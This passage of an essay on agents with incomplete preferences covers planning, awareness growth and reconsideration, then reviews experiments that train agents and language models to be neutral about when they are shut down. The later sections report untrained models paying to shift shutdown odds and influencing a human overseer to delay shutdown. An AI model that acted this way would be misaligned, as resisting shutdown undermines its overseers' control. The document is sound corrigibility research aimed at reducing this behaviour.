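| 12 | 1 | 0 |

Here, too, an agent can rely on a record of its past choices instead of planning far ahead. If Kay remembers her first split trip and what she could have had instead, she can refuse a second one even if she plans only one summer at a time.

Most planners that look only a few steps ahead end their search with an estimate of everything that comes later. An agent with complete preferences needs one number for this estimate, while an agent with gaps in its preferences needs a set of vectors. The second agent's test for dominance is also more sensitive to errors. Suppose one plan leads to fifty days at the beach and another to five, with no painting in either. If Kay's estimates wrongly give the second plan a tenth of a day more painting, it no longer looks dominated, and DSM permits her to choose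 it and lose forty-five days at the beach. A similar error would hardly affect an agent with a single utility function, unless that function gave painting an enormous weight. Limiting the exchange rates, which helped the delivery firm, also helps here. If Kay would never give up more than twenty days at the beach for a day of painting, an error of a tenth of a day can hide a loss of at most two days.

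## What happens when the agent's model of the world proves wrong?

An agent plans for the decision tree it thinks it is in. If its plan covers many steps, it will probably turn out to be wrong about some part of the tree. It then has to decide how much of its plan and its record of past choices to keep.

### Three kinds of surprise

Suppose Kay has swapped her six-day holiday for the painting course and has planned what to do next. She could meet three kinds of surprise:

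- An unlikely event that she planned for. She thought the art school had a 1 per cent chance of flooding, and it floods.
- An event to which she gave probability zero. She considered whether the school might be a fraud and dismissed the idea, but it is one.
- An option she never conceived. The travel agent rings to offer her a five-day holiday in exchange for the course, which had never occurred to her.

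A resolute plan already covers the flood, because Kay gave the flood the right weight and decided how to respond to it when making the plan. Under Petersen's assumptions about chance events, a DSM agent that reconsidered after the flood would still find the plan acceptable.

The fraud is a harder case. Kay's plan may include an instruction for it, but she had no reason to choose that instruction carefully, because what she would do after an event with probability zero doesn't affect the plan's expected value. Suppose that, if the school is a fraud, its insurer will offer her a choice between a six-day and a five-day holiday. In advance, a plan to take five days is as good as a plan to take six, so DSM permits both. If Kay is resolute and happened to pick the five-day plan, she takes five days. A naive DSM agent reconsiders when the fraud is discovered and rules out the five-day holiday.

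This is an exception to Petersen's result that, for a naive chooser, a plan is acceptable later exactly when it was acceptable before. One step of the proof in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* assumes that if an event has occurred, the agent gave it a probability above zero. That is reasonable for an agent with sensible probabilities, but not for one that wrongly gave the event zero probability.

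A resolute agent has no guidance when the phone call comes, because no plan can include an instruction for an offer that nobody has thought of.

### Planning for events with probability zero

An agent can prepare for events like the fraud if it has beliefs about what would follow them. Siniscalchi's *Foundations for Structural Preferences* (2026) gives the example of a car manufacturer in the early 2000s that could research battery cars, fuel-cell cars or neither. The firm is virtually certain that neither technology works. It prefers to do nothing if research would cost it anything, however large the possible profit, but it prefers researching either technology to doing nothing if a subsidy covers the initial cost.

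The firm also cares what its plan involves if batteries do work. If it believes that fuel cells would still fail in that case, it prefers a plan that starts selling battery cars at once over one that pays for fuel cell research first. An ordinary expected utility maximiser that gave working batteries zero probability would be indifferent between the two plans.

Siniscalchi gets this result by giving the firm a separate set of beliefs for every event it might observe, including those with probability zero. He considers sequences of probability distributions that give each of these events a small positive probability and get closer and closer to the firm's beliefs. The firm prefers one plan to another if, in every such sequence, the first plan has higher expected utility from some point on. The small probabilities can therefore decide between two plans only when both have the same expected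 utility under the firm's initial beliefs.

This method can create preferential gaps. Suppose the firm believes that batteries and fuel cells won't both work, and it compares a bet that pays $1 million if batteries work with a bet that pays $1 if fuel cells work. In some sequences, the chance that batteries work shrinks like 1/n and the chance that fuel cells work shrinks like 1/n², so the first bet is better. In others the rates are reversed, and for large n the second bet is better however large the first bet's prize. The firm therefore has no preference between the bets, and raising the million to a billion doesn't change that. The gap is as permanent as those in Thornley's proposal, although the firm has complete preferences over sums of money.

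The firm can rank the bets if its beliefs connect the two events. Suppose it thinks that fuel cells can work only if batteries do, and that working batteries would give fuel cells a 50% chance. It then treats batteries as twice as likely to work as fuel cells. Siniscalchi proves that his theory departs from expected utility theory as little as possible while still letting an observer work out what the agent would believe after such events. But the theory helps only with events the agent has thought of.

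### When new options appear

Petersen uses "awareness growth" for discoveries like the phone call, in which an agent learns that an apparent end of the decision tree is another choice. If Kay had known that the travel agent might ring, her problem would have been the souring tree, and she would have ruled out five days from the start. Since the call never crossed her mind, she has faced one choice between six days and the course and another between the course and five days, without ever comparing all three. If she treats the call as a new problem, DSM permits her to accept five days after giving up six.

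Other discoveries are harmless. If Kay takes the course and then finds that she can still exchange it for her six-day holiday, she may keep it or exchange it, because both options were acceptable before. Petersen proves that an agent remains free to choose between such options after any discovery that only reveals new routes to old options, as long as the tree has no chance events.

Some discoveries show that an earlier choice was a mistake. Bradley's teacher can illustrate Petersen's example of this. She ranks Ann above Bob, ranks Bob and Carol equally, and leaves Ann and Carol unranked. Suppose she knows only about Ann and Carol and gives the prize to Carol, then learns that she could pass it on to Bob. When all three students are considered, strong maximality permits only Ann, but the teacher can no longer choose Ann. Every completion of her preferences puts Ann above Carol, so no agent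 with complete preferences would have made this mistake. Petersen therefore requires preferences to be transitive when new options can appear.

### Global-DSM

To protect Kay from the phone call, Petersen extends DSM so that it looks back across the discovery. Let T be the tree the agent had in mind at the start, T′ the tree it sees once its awareness has grown, and T* the result of attaching T′ to T at the point the agent has reached. Let M(X) be the set of strongly maximal plans in tree X. In the form in which the proofs use it, Global-DSM permits a plan p in T′ if and only if:

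- (i) p is in M(T′), and
- (ii) there is no plan q in M(T′) such that q is in M(T*) and p is not.

When the travel agent rings, T′ contains the course and the five-day holiday, and both pass clause (i). T* also contains the six-day holiday, which leaves the course in M(T*) but excludes the five-day holiday, so clause (ii) rules out the five-day holiday.

If nothing the agent can still reach is in M(T*), clause (ii) removes nothing, so the rule always leaves at least one option. Petersen also leaves out of T* anything the agent might have discovered if it had chosen differently, because the agent can't reach those options now and including them would sometimes leave the rule undefined.

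Kay now reliably refuses five days, although she has no preference between them and the course. Petersen counts this as trammelling, the gradual filling of gaps in an agent's preferences, but shows that it has a limit. All the options can be sorted into classes so that the agent can compare any two options in the same class and no two in different classes. Nothing dominates the best option in a class, so Global-DSM never forces a choice between the best options of different classes. For example, if an agent of the kind Thornley proposes has twenty possible shutdown times, it has at least twenty of these undominated options, however many new options it discovers.

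This guarantee protects the agent's freedom only among the best options still available, and after a few choices there may be only one. It also requires comparability to be transitive, which it isn't for gaps like Kay's. She can compare a dreadful holiday with both the course and the six-day holiday, but she can't compare those two with each other.

### Would complete preferences have prevented the mistake?

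Petersen claims that agents with transitive but incomplete preferences go wrong only in situations where agents with complete preferences would too. An earlier version of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* includes a formal proposition that Global-DSM keeps such agents opportunistic when their awareness grows. The later version makes the claim without the proposition.

A short argument supports this claim for trees without chance events. Suppose Kay was heading for an option that was undominated in T and that she can still reach after the discovery. If that option is also undominated in T*, she has an undominated option available. If it is dominated in T*, the option that dominates it must be new, because nothing in T dominated it, and she can still reach every new option in T*. In both cases she can reach an undominated option, and under Global-DSM she will choose one.

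The argument assumes that Kay has kept her record, which an agent with complete preferences wouldn't need.

The claim is also about the kinds of situation in which agents go wrong, not how often they do. As with Thornley's short-sighted agents, filling a gap can make missed opportunities rarer, but only if someone knows which discoveries are more likely.

### Discoveries after a coin toss

For lack of time, Petersen leaves out trees that combine unawareness with chance events, but suspects that including them wouldn't change the main conclusions. A variation on Kay's ten-day trips gives a reason to doubt this.

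A coin decides whether she travels in June (heads) or September (tails). She believes that in either month she can spend ten days at the beach or ten days painting. She plans to go to the beach after heads and paint after tails, which gives her five expected days of each. Whichever way the coin lands, she then discovers that the split trip is also available, with four days of each activity.

If the coin lands heads, adding the discovery to Kay's old tree gives her a new plan of taking the split trip after heads and painting after tails. This plan averages two days of beach and seven of painting, and no other plan dominates it, so a direct extension of Global-DSM permits the split trip. If the coin lands tails, the corresponding plan averages seven days of beach and two of painting, and the rule again permits the trip. Kay may therefore take the split trip whichever way the coin lands. She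 would then get four days of each activity, whereas her original plan would have given her an average of five of each.

No agent that maximised a weighted average of beach and painting days would do this, because no weighting makes the split trip best. So, on Petersen's way of comparing gambles, an agent with preference gaps can make a mistake that an agent with complete preferences would avoid. Kay could avoid it too if she realised that she would also have discovered the split trip after tails. But Global-DSM leaves out discoveries in places she can no longer reach. An extension of it to chance events would have to include at least some of those discoveries.

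### The seven-day holiday that never existed

Petersen's examples of awareness growth add options to the tree, but a discovery can also remove one. Suppose a brochure says that anyone with a place on the painting course can exchange it for a seven-day holiday (A+). Kay gives up her six-day holiday (A) for the course (B) to get the seven-day holiday, then learns that the seven-day holiday never existed.

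What she should do now depends on what she can still have. She might be able to keep the course or go back to six days. She might be able to keep the course or take five days (A−). Or she might already have handed in her place on the course, so that the travel agent can offer her only the six-day holiday or a shortened course (B−). She could handle these cases in several ways:

| Still available | Replan from scratch | Follow the old plan as far as possible | Global-DSM, counting A+ | Global-DSM, not counting A+ |
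|---|---|---|---|---|
| B or A | Either | A | B | Either |
| B or A− | Either | A− | B | B |
| A or B− | Either | A | Either | A |

If Kay replans from scratch, she may end up with five days after giving up six, or with a shortened course after giving up the full one.

Following the old plan "as far as possible" can mean different things. The table is based on the assumption that Kay wanted a long holiday and so takes the longest one left, which guarantees that she loses a day in the second case. If she carries out only the steps that are still possible, she keeps the course when she still has it, but has no guidance in the last case.

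Counting the seven-day holiday as an option she once had leads to stranger results. In the first case, it bars her from going back to six days because they are worse than a holiday nobody could have taken. This does her no harm by her own preferences but restricts her for no good reason. In the last case, it can do harm. The imaginary seven-day holiday is better than six days, and the full course is better than the shortened one, so both of her remaining options are dominated in the grand tree. Clause (ii) then removes neither, and she may take the shortened course although she could have kept the full one.

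If she deletes the seven-day holiday from the tree, she gets a sensible answer in every case. So an option she merely believed in should stop counting once she no longer believes in it. She remembers lost options to avoid ending up with less than she could have had, and she could never have had seven days. Her old belief still matters for judging whether the first swap was reasonable. It was, and any agent that preferred seven days to six and trusted the brochure would have made it. This supports Petersen's view that such mistakes come from what the agent knows. If the travel agent had only the five-day holiday left, both kinds of agent would be stuck with it.

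But Kay can correct the record only if she has kept enough of it. An agent that trusts its tree can forget any lost option that isn't better than something it can still choose. After the first swap, Kay expected to choose between the course and the seven-day holiday. The six-day holiday isn't better than either, so she could have deleted it from her list. She would then have no reason to refuse the five-day offer when it arrives. So an agent that may be wrong about the tree needs a longer record than one that can't be, and it should be slow to delete options just because it expects something better.

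### Staged surprises and outdated plans

If Kay discarded her whole record whenever something surprised her, she would avoid outdated entries, but a trader could erase the record by staging surprises. The trader could then exploit her as fast as they could exploit an agent that forgot everything each night.

If she never reconsiders, she keeps carrying out plans after the reasons for them have gone. She might give up her place on the course and go to the airport for a holiday that doesn't exist. A trader can also exploit this habit. He only has to promise her seven days to get her to give up six, and if she never removes the promise from her record, it may stop her from taking the six days back.

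Kay can avoid most of this dilemma by correcting individual entries. The news about the seven-day holiday gives her a reason to delete that entry, but not the entry for the six-day holiday, which she held. To get her to delete that one too, a trader would have to convince her that the six-day holiday was never available or that she had misjudged it, perhaps because the hotel was a building site. A trader could do this more easily with options she has only read about, so an agent should trust its record of what it has held more than its record of what others have promised it.

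The same approach works for plans. McClennen defends resolute choice on the grounds that the agent can justify the plan both when making it and when acting on it. This suggests that the agent should reopen the parts of a plan that it can no longer justify. Once Kay knows the truth about the seven-day holiday, she can't justify waiting for it. She can still justify refusing five days, because she did give up six. So a surprise may release her from one step of her plan and leave another in force. Petersen's results on awareness growth are for naive choice, and for resolute choice Petersen refers readers to Macé and colleagues (2023).

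### How often should an agent reconsider?

An agent also has to decide when to look for problems with its plan. Michael Bratman's advice to stick to a plan as long as nothing is wrong with it doesn't specify how hard to look. His work is the basis of the belief-desire-intention architecture for artificial agents, which separates what an agent believes, wants and has committed to doing. One module in this architecture controls when the agent reopens a commitment. In *Intention reconsideration in artificial agents*, Cariani (2024) argues that the principles others have proposed for this module are too vague, too specific to one task or too demanding to compute. Ideally, an agent would reconsider only when doing so would change its plan, but it often can't know that without reconsidering.

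Computer scientists have studied this problem in Tileworld, a simulated world that Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette introduced in *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990). The world changes unpredictably, even while the simulated robot in it is thinking, and the experimenter can adjust both the robot and the world. Pollack and Ringuette hypothesized that the best way for the robot to manage its reasoning would depend largely on its environment.

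Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested this in a simplified Tileworld, a grid where holes appear and later disappear and an agent scores points by reaching them in time. They compared bold agents, which finish their current plan before thinking again, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. They varied how fast the world changed and measured the share of available points each agent scored.

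Cautious agents did worse than bold ones when the world changed slowly, because they spent time reconsidering plans that were still good. They did better when the world changed quickly, because they noticed sooner that a hole had gone or a more attractive one had appeared.

A simple model shows why. Suppose an agent's goal has a small chance h of disappearing at each step, a check takes as long as c steps, and the agent checks every k steps. For each step it takes, it loses c/k to checking and, on average, about hk/2 to walking towards goals that no longer exist. The total loss is smallest when

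k = √(2c/h).

If a check takes half a step and the goal has a 1 per cent chance of disappearing at each step, the agent should check every ten steps. If the chance is 0.01 per cent, it should check every hundred. (These numbers are illustrative and don't come from the experiments.)

The Tileworld agents had complete preferences, since they could compare any two holes by their points and distance. The trade-off between thinking time and outdated plans should be the same for agents with preferential gaps, because it depends on how the world changes and how long the agent takes to think. But these agents can lose more time by reconsidering. If an agent with complete preferences reconsiders without learning anything new, it usually returns to the same plan and loses only the time it spent thinking. An agent with gaps may choose a different goal and turn round, like the mule between the hay and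 the water. DSM prevents this only if the agent has kept its record and counts delay as a loss. If turning round wastes an average of four steps each time the agent reconsiders, c rises from 0.5 to 4.5 in the first example, and the best interval rises from ten steps to thirty.

An agent with gaps in its preferences also gains less from looking for new options. A Tileworld agent has a reason to switch targets when a more valuable hole appears nearby. If Kay hears about a new holiday on her way to the painting course, she has no reason to switch unless the holiday is good enough that she prefers it to the course. But she has just as much reason as anyone else to find out whether the course still exists.

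A designer could therefore have the agent check often whether its present goal is still achievable, which usually takes little effort and can't make it waver between goals. The agent would reopen the choice between incomparable goals only if its present goal was no longer achievable or it had found something it strictly preferred.

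## What experiments with trained agents show

In the experiments closest to the debate about incomplete preferences, researchers train artificial agents to have a preferential gap and then measure how well the agents pursue a goal. These experiments grew out of Thornley's shutdown proposal, so the gap is between runs of different lengths.

### The same-length condition

The central condition of the proposal is Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). An agent that satisfies POST has preferences between many pairs of runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. If its goal is to collect coins, it prefers a five-minute run with three coins to a five-minute run with two, but it has no preference between either of these and a ten-minute run. This lack of preference is a preferential gap because adding a coin to the five-minute run doesn't create a preference.

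Outside a laboratory, an agent rarely knows when it will be shut down, so it has to choose between gambles. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) argue that a competent agent that satisfies POST will also be neutral, meaning that it never gives up anything to shift probability from one trajectory length to another. Their proof needs further conditions, including Negative Dominance, which Lederman defends and Petersen's framework doesn't require. It also assumes that an agent with no preference between two prospects won't give up anything to make one of them more likely.

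The last condition doesn't follow from DSM. Under some completions of the agent's preferences, but not others, a long run is valuable enough to justify giving something up for a better chance of one, so DSM permits the agent to make that sacrifice or refuse it. Whether agents trained to satisfy POST refuse is therefore partly a question for experiments.

### A reward for varying the length

Thornley and colleagues train agents with Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). The agent plays the same small game many times in a row. On the i-th play, its reward for collecting a coin of value c is

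λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is how many times in the series the agent has already chosen a run of this length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could have collected in a run of this length.

Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent always collects as much as it can, so that only the first factor matters. It earns 1 on the first play. If that was a long run, a second long run earns 0.95 and a short one earns 1.05. After two long runs, a third earns 0.90 and a short one earns 1.11. Over a series of 32 plays, the expected totals are:

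| How the agent chooses | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Long run every time | 15.9 |
| Fair coin every time | 32.7 |
| Sixteen long runs, then sixteen short ones | 36.9 |

The last row shows why the experimenters don't let the agent observe or remember its choices in earlier plays. If it could count plays, it would learn a fixed pattern, but an agent that can't tell one play from another can vary its choice only by choosing at random. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy for such an agent chooses each length with equal probability and collects as much as possible in each. The restriction applies only to earlier plays, so in principle an agent could still keep, within a single run, the record of declined options that DSM requires.

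### The 2024 gridworld study

Thornley and colleagues first tested DReST in gridworlds, which are small mazes made of squares. In their main example, a run lasts four steps unless the agent moves onto a button, which extends it to eight. The best coin the agent can reach in a short run is worth 2, but in a long run it can reach one worth 3. They trained ten agents with DReST and ten default agents whose reward was only the value of the coins. Each agent trained for 131,072 runs using a basic method that stores separate action probabilities for every situation.

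Each agent received two scores, one for usefulness and one for neutrality. Usefulness is the expected share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length of run it has chosen. Neutrality measures how evenly the agent chooses between lengths, using the formula −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each length. With two lengths, neutrality is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each equally often.

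| Agents | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.936 | 0.199 |
| DReST | 0.900 | 0.995 |

The DReST agents achieved an almost even split with a loss of about four percentage points of usefulness, and they learned about as quickly as the default agents.

Results from two other grids match the pattern of a preferential gap. In one, DReST agents reliably chose a long run with a coin worth 2 over a long run with a coin worth 1, but chose at random between the better long run and a short run with a coin worth 1. In the other, they chose at random between a long run and a short run, each with a coin worth 1. However, Thornley and colleagues trained separate agents for each grid, so no single agent showed the whole pattern.

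In another experiment, the reward wasn't divided by m, since in a realistic task a designer may not know how much the agent could have achieved. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 even when one length offered ten times as much as the other. A score of 0.5 means choosing the less-chosen length about 11 per cent of the time, so these agents strongly favoured one length but still chose at random.

### Neural networks and unfamiliar grids

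Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested whether the behaviour carries over to grids the agent has not seen. They trained neural networks on 976 grids, between three and five squares wide, and tested them on 200 others. They trained five agents with each of two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, for 100 million steps. In the paper's example grid, a run lasts two steps, or three if the agent presses the button.

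| Agent | Usefulness on training grids | Usefulness on new grids | Neutrality on new grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, default | 0.947 | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.886 | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, default | 0.911 | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.921 | 0.742 | 0.769 |

On new grids, the DReST agents were 11 per cent more useful than the default agents with PPO and 17 per cent more useful with A2C (the paper reports 18). They overtook the default agents within the first 10 million steps, so playing each grid 32 times in a row didn't slow them down. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from memorising the training grids.

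That explanation is plausible, but the comparison isn't quite even. The researchers tried 48 combinations of settings for the DReST agents with PPO and 18 for the default ones, and some other guard against overfitting might help the default agents just as much. The 200 test grids also include only about 25 basic designs, each in eight rotated or reflected versions.

PPO agents did much better on new grids when their training was more varied. Agents that trained for 20 million steps on only the 34 basic designs scored 0.51 for usefulness and 0.52 for neutrality, while those trained on the full training set scored 0.74 and 0.81.

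Even the best agents missed about a quarter of the available coin value on new grids. Some of that loss could be drift, where an agent set off for the button, turned back towards a coin and ran out of time. But the default agents missed about a third, and they almost never varied their choice of length, so poor navigation probably caused much of the loss.

### Language models

Cullen and colleagues also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on multiple-choice descriptions of grids. In a thousand test questions, it chose the best long run 436 times and the best short run 564 times. The split stayed close to even although the long run's coin was worth between 1 and 25 more than the short run's. If the model had been indifferent between the two runs, it would have come to favor the long run as the difference grew. This is better evidence of a gap in preferences than the 2024 results,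 because one model made all the choices.

Another experiment tested whether the model would influence a human overseer to delay shutdown when doing so worsened its results. DReST training reduced how often it did so from 91 to 47 per cent. A coin toss would give about the same rate, so the model may just have become more random.

The revised version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* contains a better test, with two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The training questions describe tasks such as writing a policy memo. The model can keep the default shutdown time or ask for longer, and either way it can do better or worse work. In a second set of questions, unlike any in training, the model can pay to change the odds of shutdown.

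In one scenario, the model is drafting a speech for a mayor. It has a 60 per cent chance of being shut down early, with a draft that scores 4, and a 40 per cent chance of being shut down late, with a draft that scores 9. The model can spend time changing these chances to 30 and 70 per cent, but the draft will then score 3 or 8. An agent that maximises its expected score does this, because the expected score rises from 6.0 to 6.5. An agent that is neutral about when it is shut down doesn't, because the draft is a point worse whenever shutdown comes.

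| Model | Chance of choosing a long run, before and after DReST | Chance of paying to change the odds, before and after DReST |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99.5% → 48.7% | 62.0% → 29.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 78.9% → 50.2% | 41.8% → 22.7% |

Both models ended up well below 50 per cent in the last column, so added randomness can't fully explain the result. After training, paying was the more likely answer on fewer than 1 per cent of the questions. This supports Thornley's prediction that POST tends to lead to neutrality.

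But a model that samples its answers would still pay 20–30% of the time. Thornley defines a lack of preference as choosing at random, so these models have no preference about paying under that definition, whereas a neutral agent would reliably refuse. Llama also became less likely to influence shutdown even when doing so would have improved its work at every length. Part of its apparent neutrality may therefore be a general tendency to avoid influencing shutdown.

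The questions mention runs of tens of thousands of steps, but the model answers each with a single letter. It chooses between descriptions of long plans and never has to carry one out.

### Usefulness within a given length

The usefulness score compares the agent only with others that chose the same length of run. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this hides what an agent loses by sometimes choosing the short run. In Cullen and colleagues' example grid, the best coin is worth 2 in a short run and 4 in a long one. An agent that always takes the long run collects 4, and one that picks each length at random half the time collects 3 on average, but both have a usefulness of 1. If the long run's coin were worth 400, the first agent would collect 400 and the second would average 201.

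Thorstad points out that the loss can be arbitrarily large, which is true of the number of coins. As a proportion, the loss from an even split between two lengths is never more than half, though an even split between ten could lose up to 90 per cent.

Thornley replies that an agent in the wider world can seldom be certain of settling how long it runs. It will choose between gambles, and a neutral agent will then act roughly like someone who is sure she can't affect when she will die but still wants to use her time well. Such an agent could achieve a lot, but it would turn down extra time, however valuable, if it had to give anything up to get it. Thornley accepts this because an agent that gives something up for more time might also resist shutdown. Cullen and colleagues recognise that their score differs from the ordinary idea of usefulness, and plan to measure what neutral agents achieve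 overall.

### What the agents did not have to do

These agents choose between incomparable options once per run, when they decide whether to extend it. None of them uses DSM, the Caprice Rule or a stored plan. Nobody tries to exploit them, and the grids change only when the agent takes a coin or presses the button. The experiments therefore don't test whether an agent with gaps in its preferences can keep to a course of action through dozens of choices.

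The experiments suggest one way to prevent drift without an explicit rule. An agent that wavers between the button and a coin until its time runs out gets no reward, so DReST rewards it for following through. Runs in the grids continue until time is up, which also avoids the problem that POST creates when a run ends as soon as the agent reaches its goal. But drift does little harm over such short distances. For the mule between hay and water, the harm from dithering grows with the square of the distance, so good scores in runs of eight steps are weak evidence about runs of eight hundred.

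The neural networks receive the starting grid alongside the current one, because their reward depends on what was available at the start. In principle, an agent could use this simple record to work out which options it has given up. Researchers could test whether it does by altering the starting grid it receives halfway through a run.

### Does capability bring completeness?

If Wentworth and Gillen are right, more capable agents should act more as if their preferences were complete. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported evidence consistent with this in 2025. They asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, fitted utility functions to the answers, and found that more capable models had more coherent preferences.

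One difficulty with this method is that a model must name one of two outcomes even when it has a gap between them. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, analyse the same problem in the people whose judgements companies use to train language models. These people must pick one of two answers. Benavoli and colleagues prove that someone who must choose between incomparable answers will look irrational to a system that learns from her, since she may pick the other one next time.

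A researcher who fits a single utility function to such choices will read an even split as equal value. She would need the small-improvement test to tell whether it is instead a gap in the agent's preferences. A model that splits evenly less often is more decisive, but its remaining even splits could still reflect either equal value or a gap.

Decisiveness could also come from the training method. Developers commonly use people's forced choices between answers to train a reward model, which gives each answer a single score, and then train the language model to score well. This pushes the language model towards a complete ranking whether or not competence requires one. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare models that differ in ability but had the same kind of preference training.

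The DReST results show that training can also create gaps in an agent's preferences. Before training, Qwen almost always chose the longer run with the higher score. Afterwards, it split its choices evenly between longer and shorter runs, and still chose the better of two runs of the same length. The experiments didn't test whether the gap would persist after further training on harder tasks.

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that current AI agents can't recognise incomparable options. A weighted sum of objectives makes every pair of options comparable, while an undominated set can include pairs that are exactly equal or easy to rank. For example, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake could both be undominated if one objective is to save lives and another is to eat cake. So neither method identifies the cases in which a person would stop and deliberate.

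Wang is right that an undominated set doesn't reveal preferential gaps, as the delivery firm's wasteful schedule also shows. But DReST agents maximise a reward and still behave as if they had a gap, because the designer decided in advance which options they should treat as incomparable. The agents don't have to recognise hard choices themselves. That behaviour is enough for Thornley's purposes, but not for an assistant that should recognise when its user faces a hard choice.

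Wang also argues that current agents can only pick arbitrarily when they face a hard choice, because they lack the autonomy to resolve it by revising their objectives. For planning, an arbitrary pick is often good enough if the agent sticks to it, as in Wang's example of choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona for a holiday.

### A test that would separate the three views

A decisive experiment would need many successive choices between incomparable goals. It could use the same kind of grid. The agent passes through a row of rooms, each with a red job ten steps to one side of the door and a blue job ten steps to the other. Finishing a job earns a token of that colour worth six points, and the agent can finish only one job per room before a deadline. At the exit, a trader offers swaps that follow Kay's souring tree in some rooms and her sweetening tree in others.

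In half the runs, the trader's offers are random. In the other half, the trader sees everything the agent has done and chooses the offers most likely to make it lose points. In some runs of each kind, a job disappears while the agent is walking towards it, or the trader makes a kind of offer the agent has never seen.

Runs should last 1, 4, 16 or 64 rooms. An agent that tosses a coin at every gap has only a 1 per cent chance of getting through sixteen souring trees without a loss, so even 16-room runs would quickly distinguish it from an agent that follows DSM. The researchers should also vary how far ahead the agents can plan, from two rooms to the whole run.

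They would compare five agents with the same network, training time and computing power:

- one with a gap between the colours that reconsiders at every step;
- one with the same gap that follows DSM and keeps a record of what it has declined;
- one with the same gap that draws up a plan at the start and carries it out;
- one that draws a fixed exchange rate between red and blue points at the start of each run and maximises the total;
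- one that uses the same exchange rate in every run.

A version of DReST that discounts repeated choices of one colour, instead of one length, could create the gap in the first three. Before the main runs, the researchers would use the small-improvement test to check that an agent that chooses at random between a red job and a blue job worth six points each still does so when the red job is worth seven.

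Four measures would be enough:

1. Points lost to the trader, compared with what the agent could have kept.
2. Jobs finished, whatever their colour. This is what an employer who wanted the work done would care about.
3. The agent's shortfall under the exchange rate that makes it look best. For Kay's split trip, this is 20 per cent (a value of 4 instead of 5).
4. Whether the agent pays to protect its current goal. Halfway through some runs, it gets an unexpected chance to give up one point, whatever happens next, to make a job of the colour it is pursuing more likely to appear in the next room.

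The three views predict different results for the agents that follow DSM or a plan:

| View | Prediction for long runs |
|---|---|
| Planning ahead makes gaps workable | They lose nothing avoidable to the trader, finish about as many jobs as the agents with exchange rates, and don't reliably pay to protect a colour |
| A competent planner acts as if its preferences were complete | The better they perform, the more reliably they pay to protect the colour they are pursuing |
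| Avoiding exploitation is too weak a test | They lose nothing avoidable to the trader, but finish fewer jobs or have a larger shortfall, and the difference grows with the number of rooms |

If the agents with exchange rates do just as badly when they can see only two rooms ahead, short foresight, rather than the gap in preferences, explains the poor performance.

Finally, the researchers should train all the agents further, rewarding them only for finishing jobs, and then repeat the small-improvement test. If the agents with gaps finish more jobs and still choose at random when one colour is worth slightly more, that would count against the view that agents' preferences become complete as they become more competent. If the gaps close, the researchers should repeat the training with a small reward for keeping them, to measure how much keeping the gaps reduces performance.
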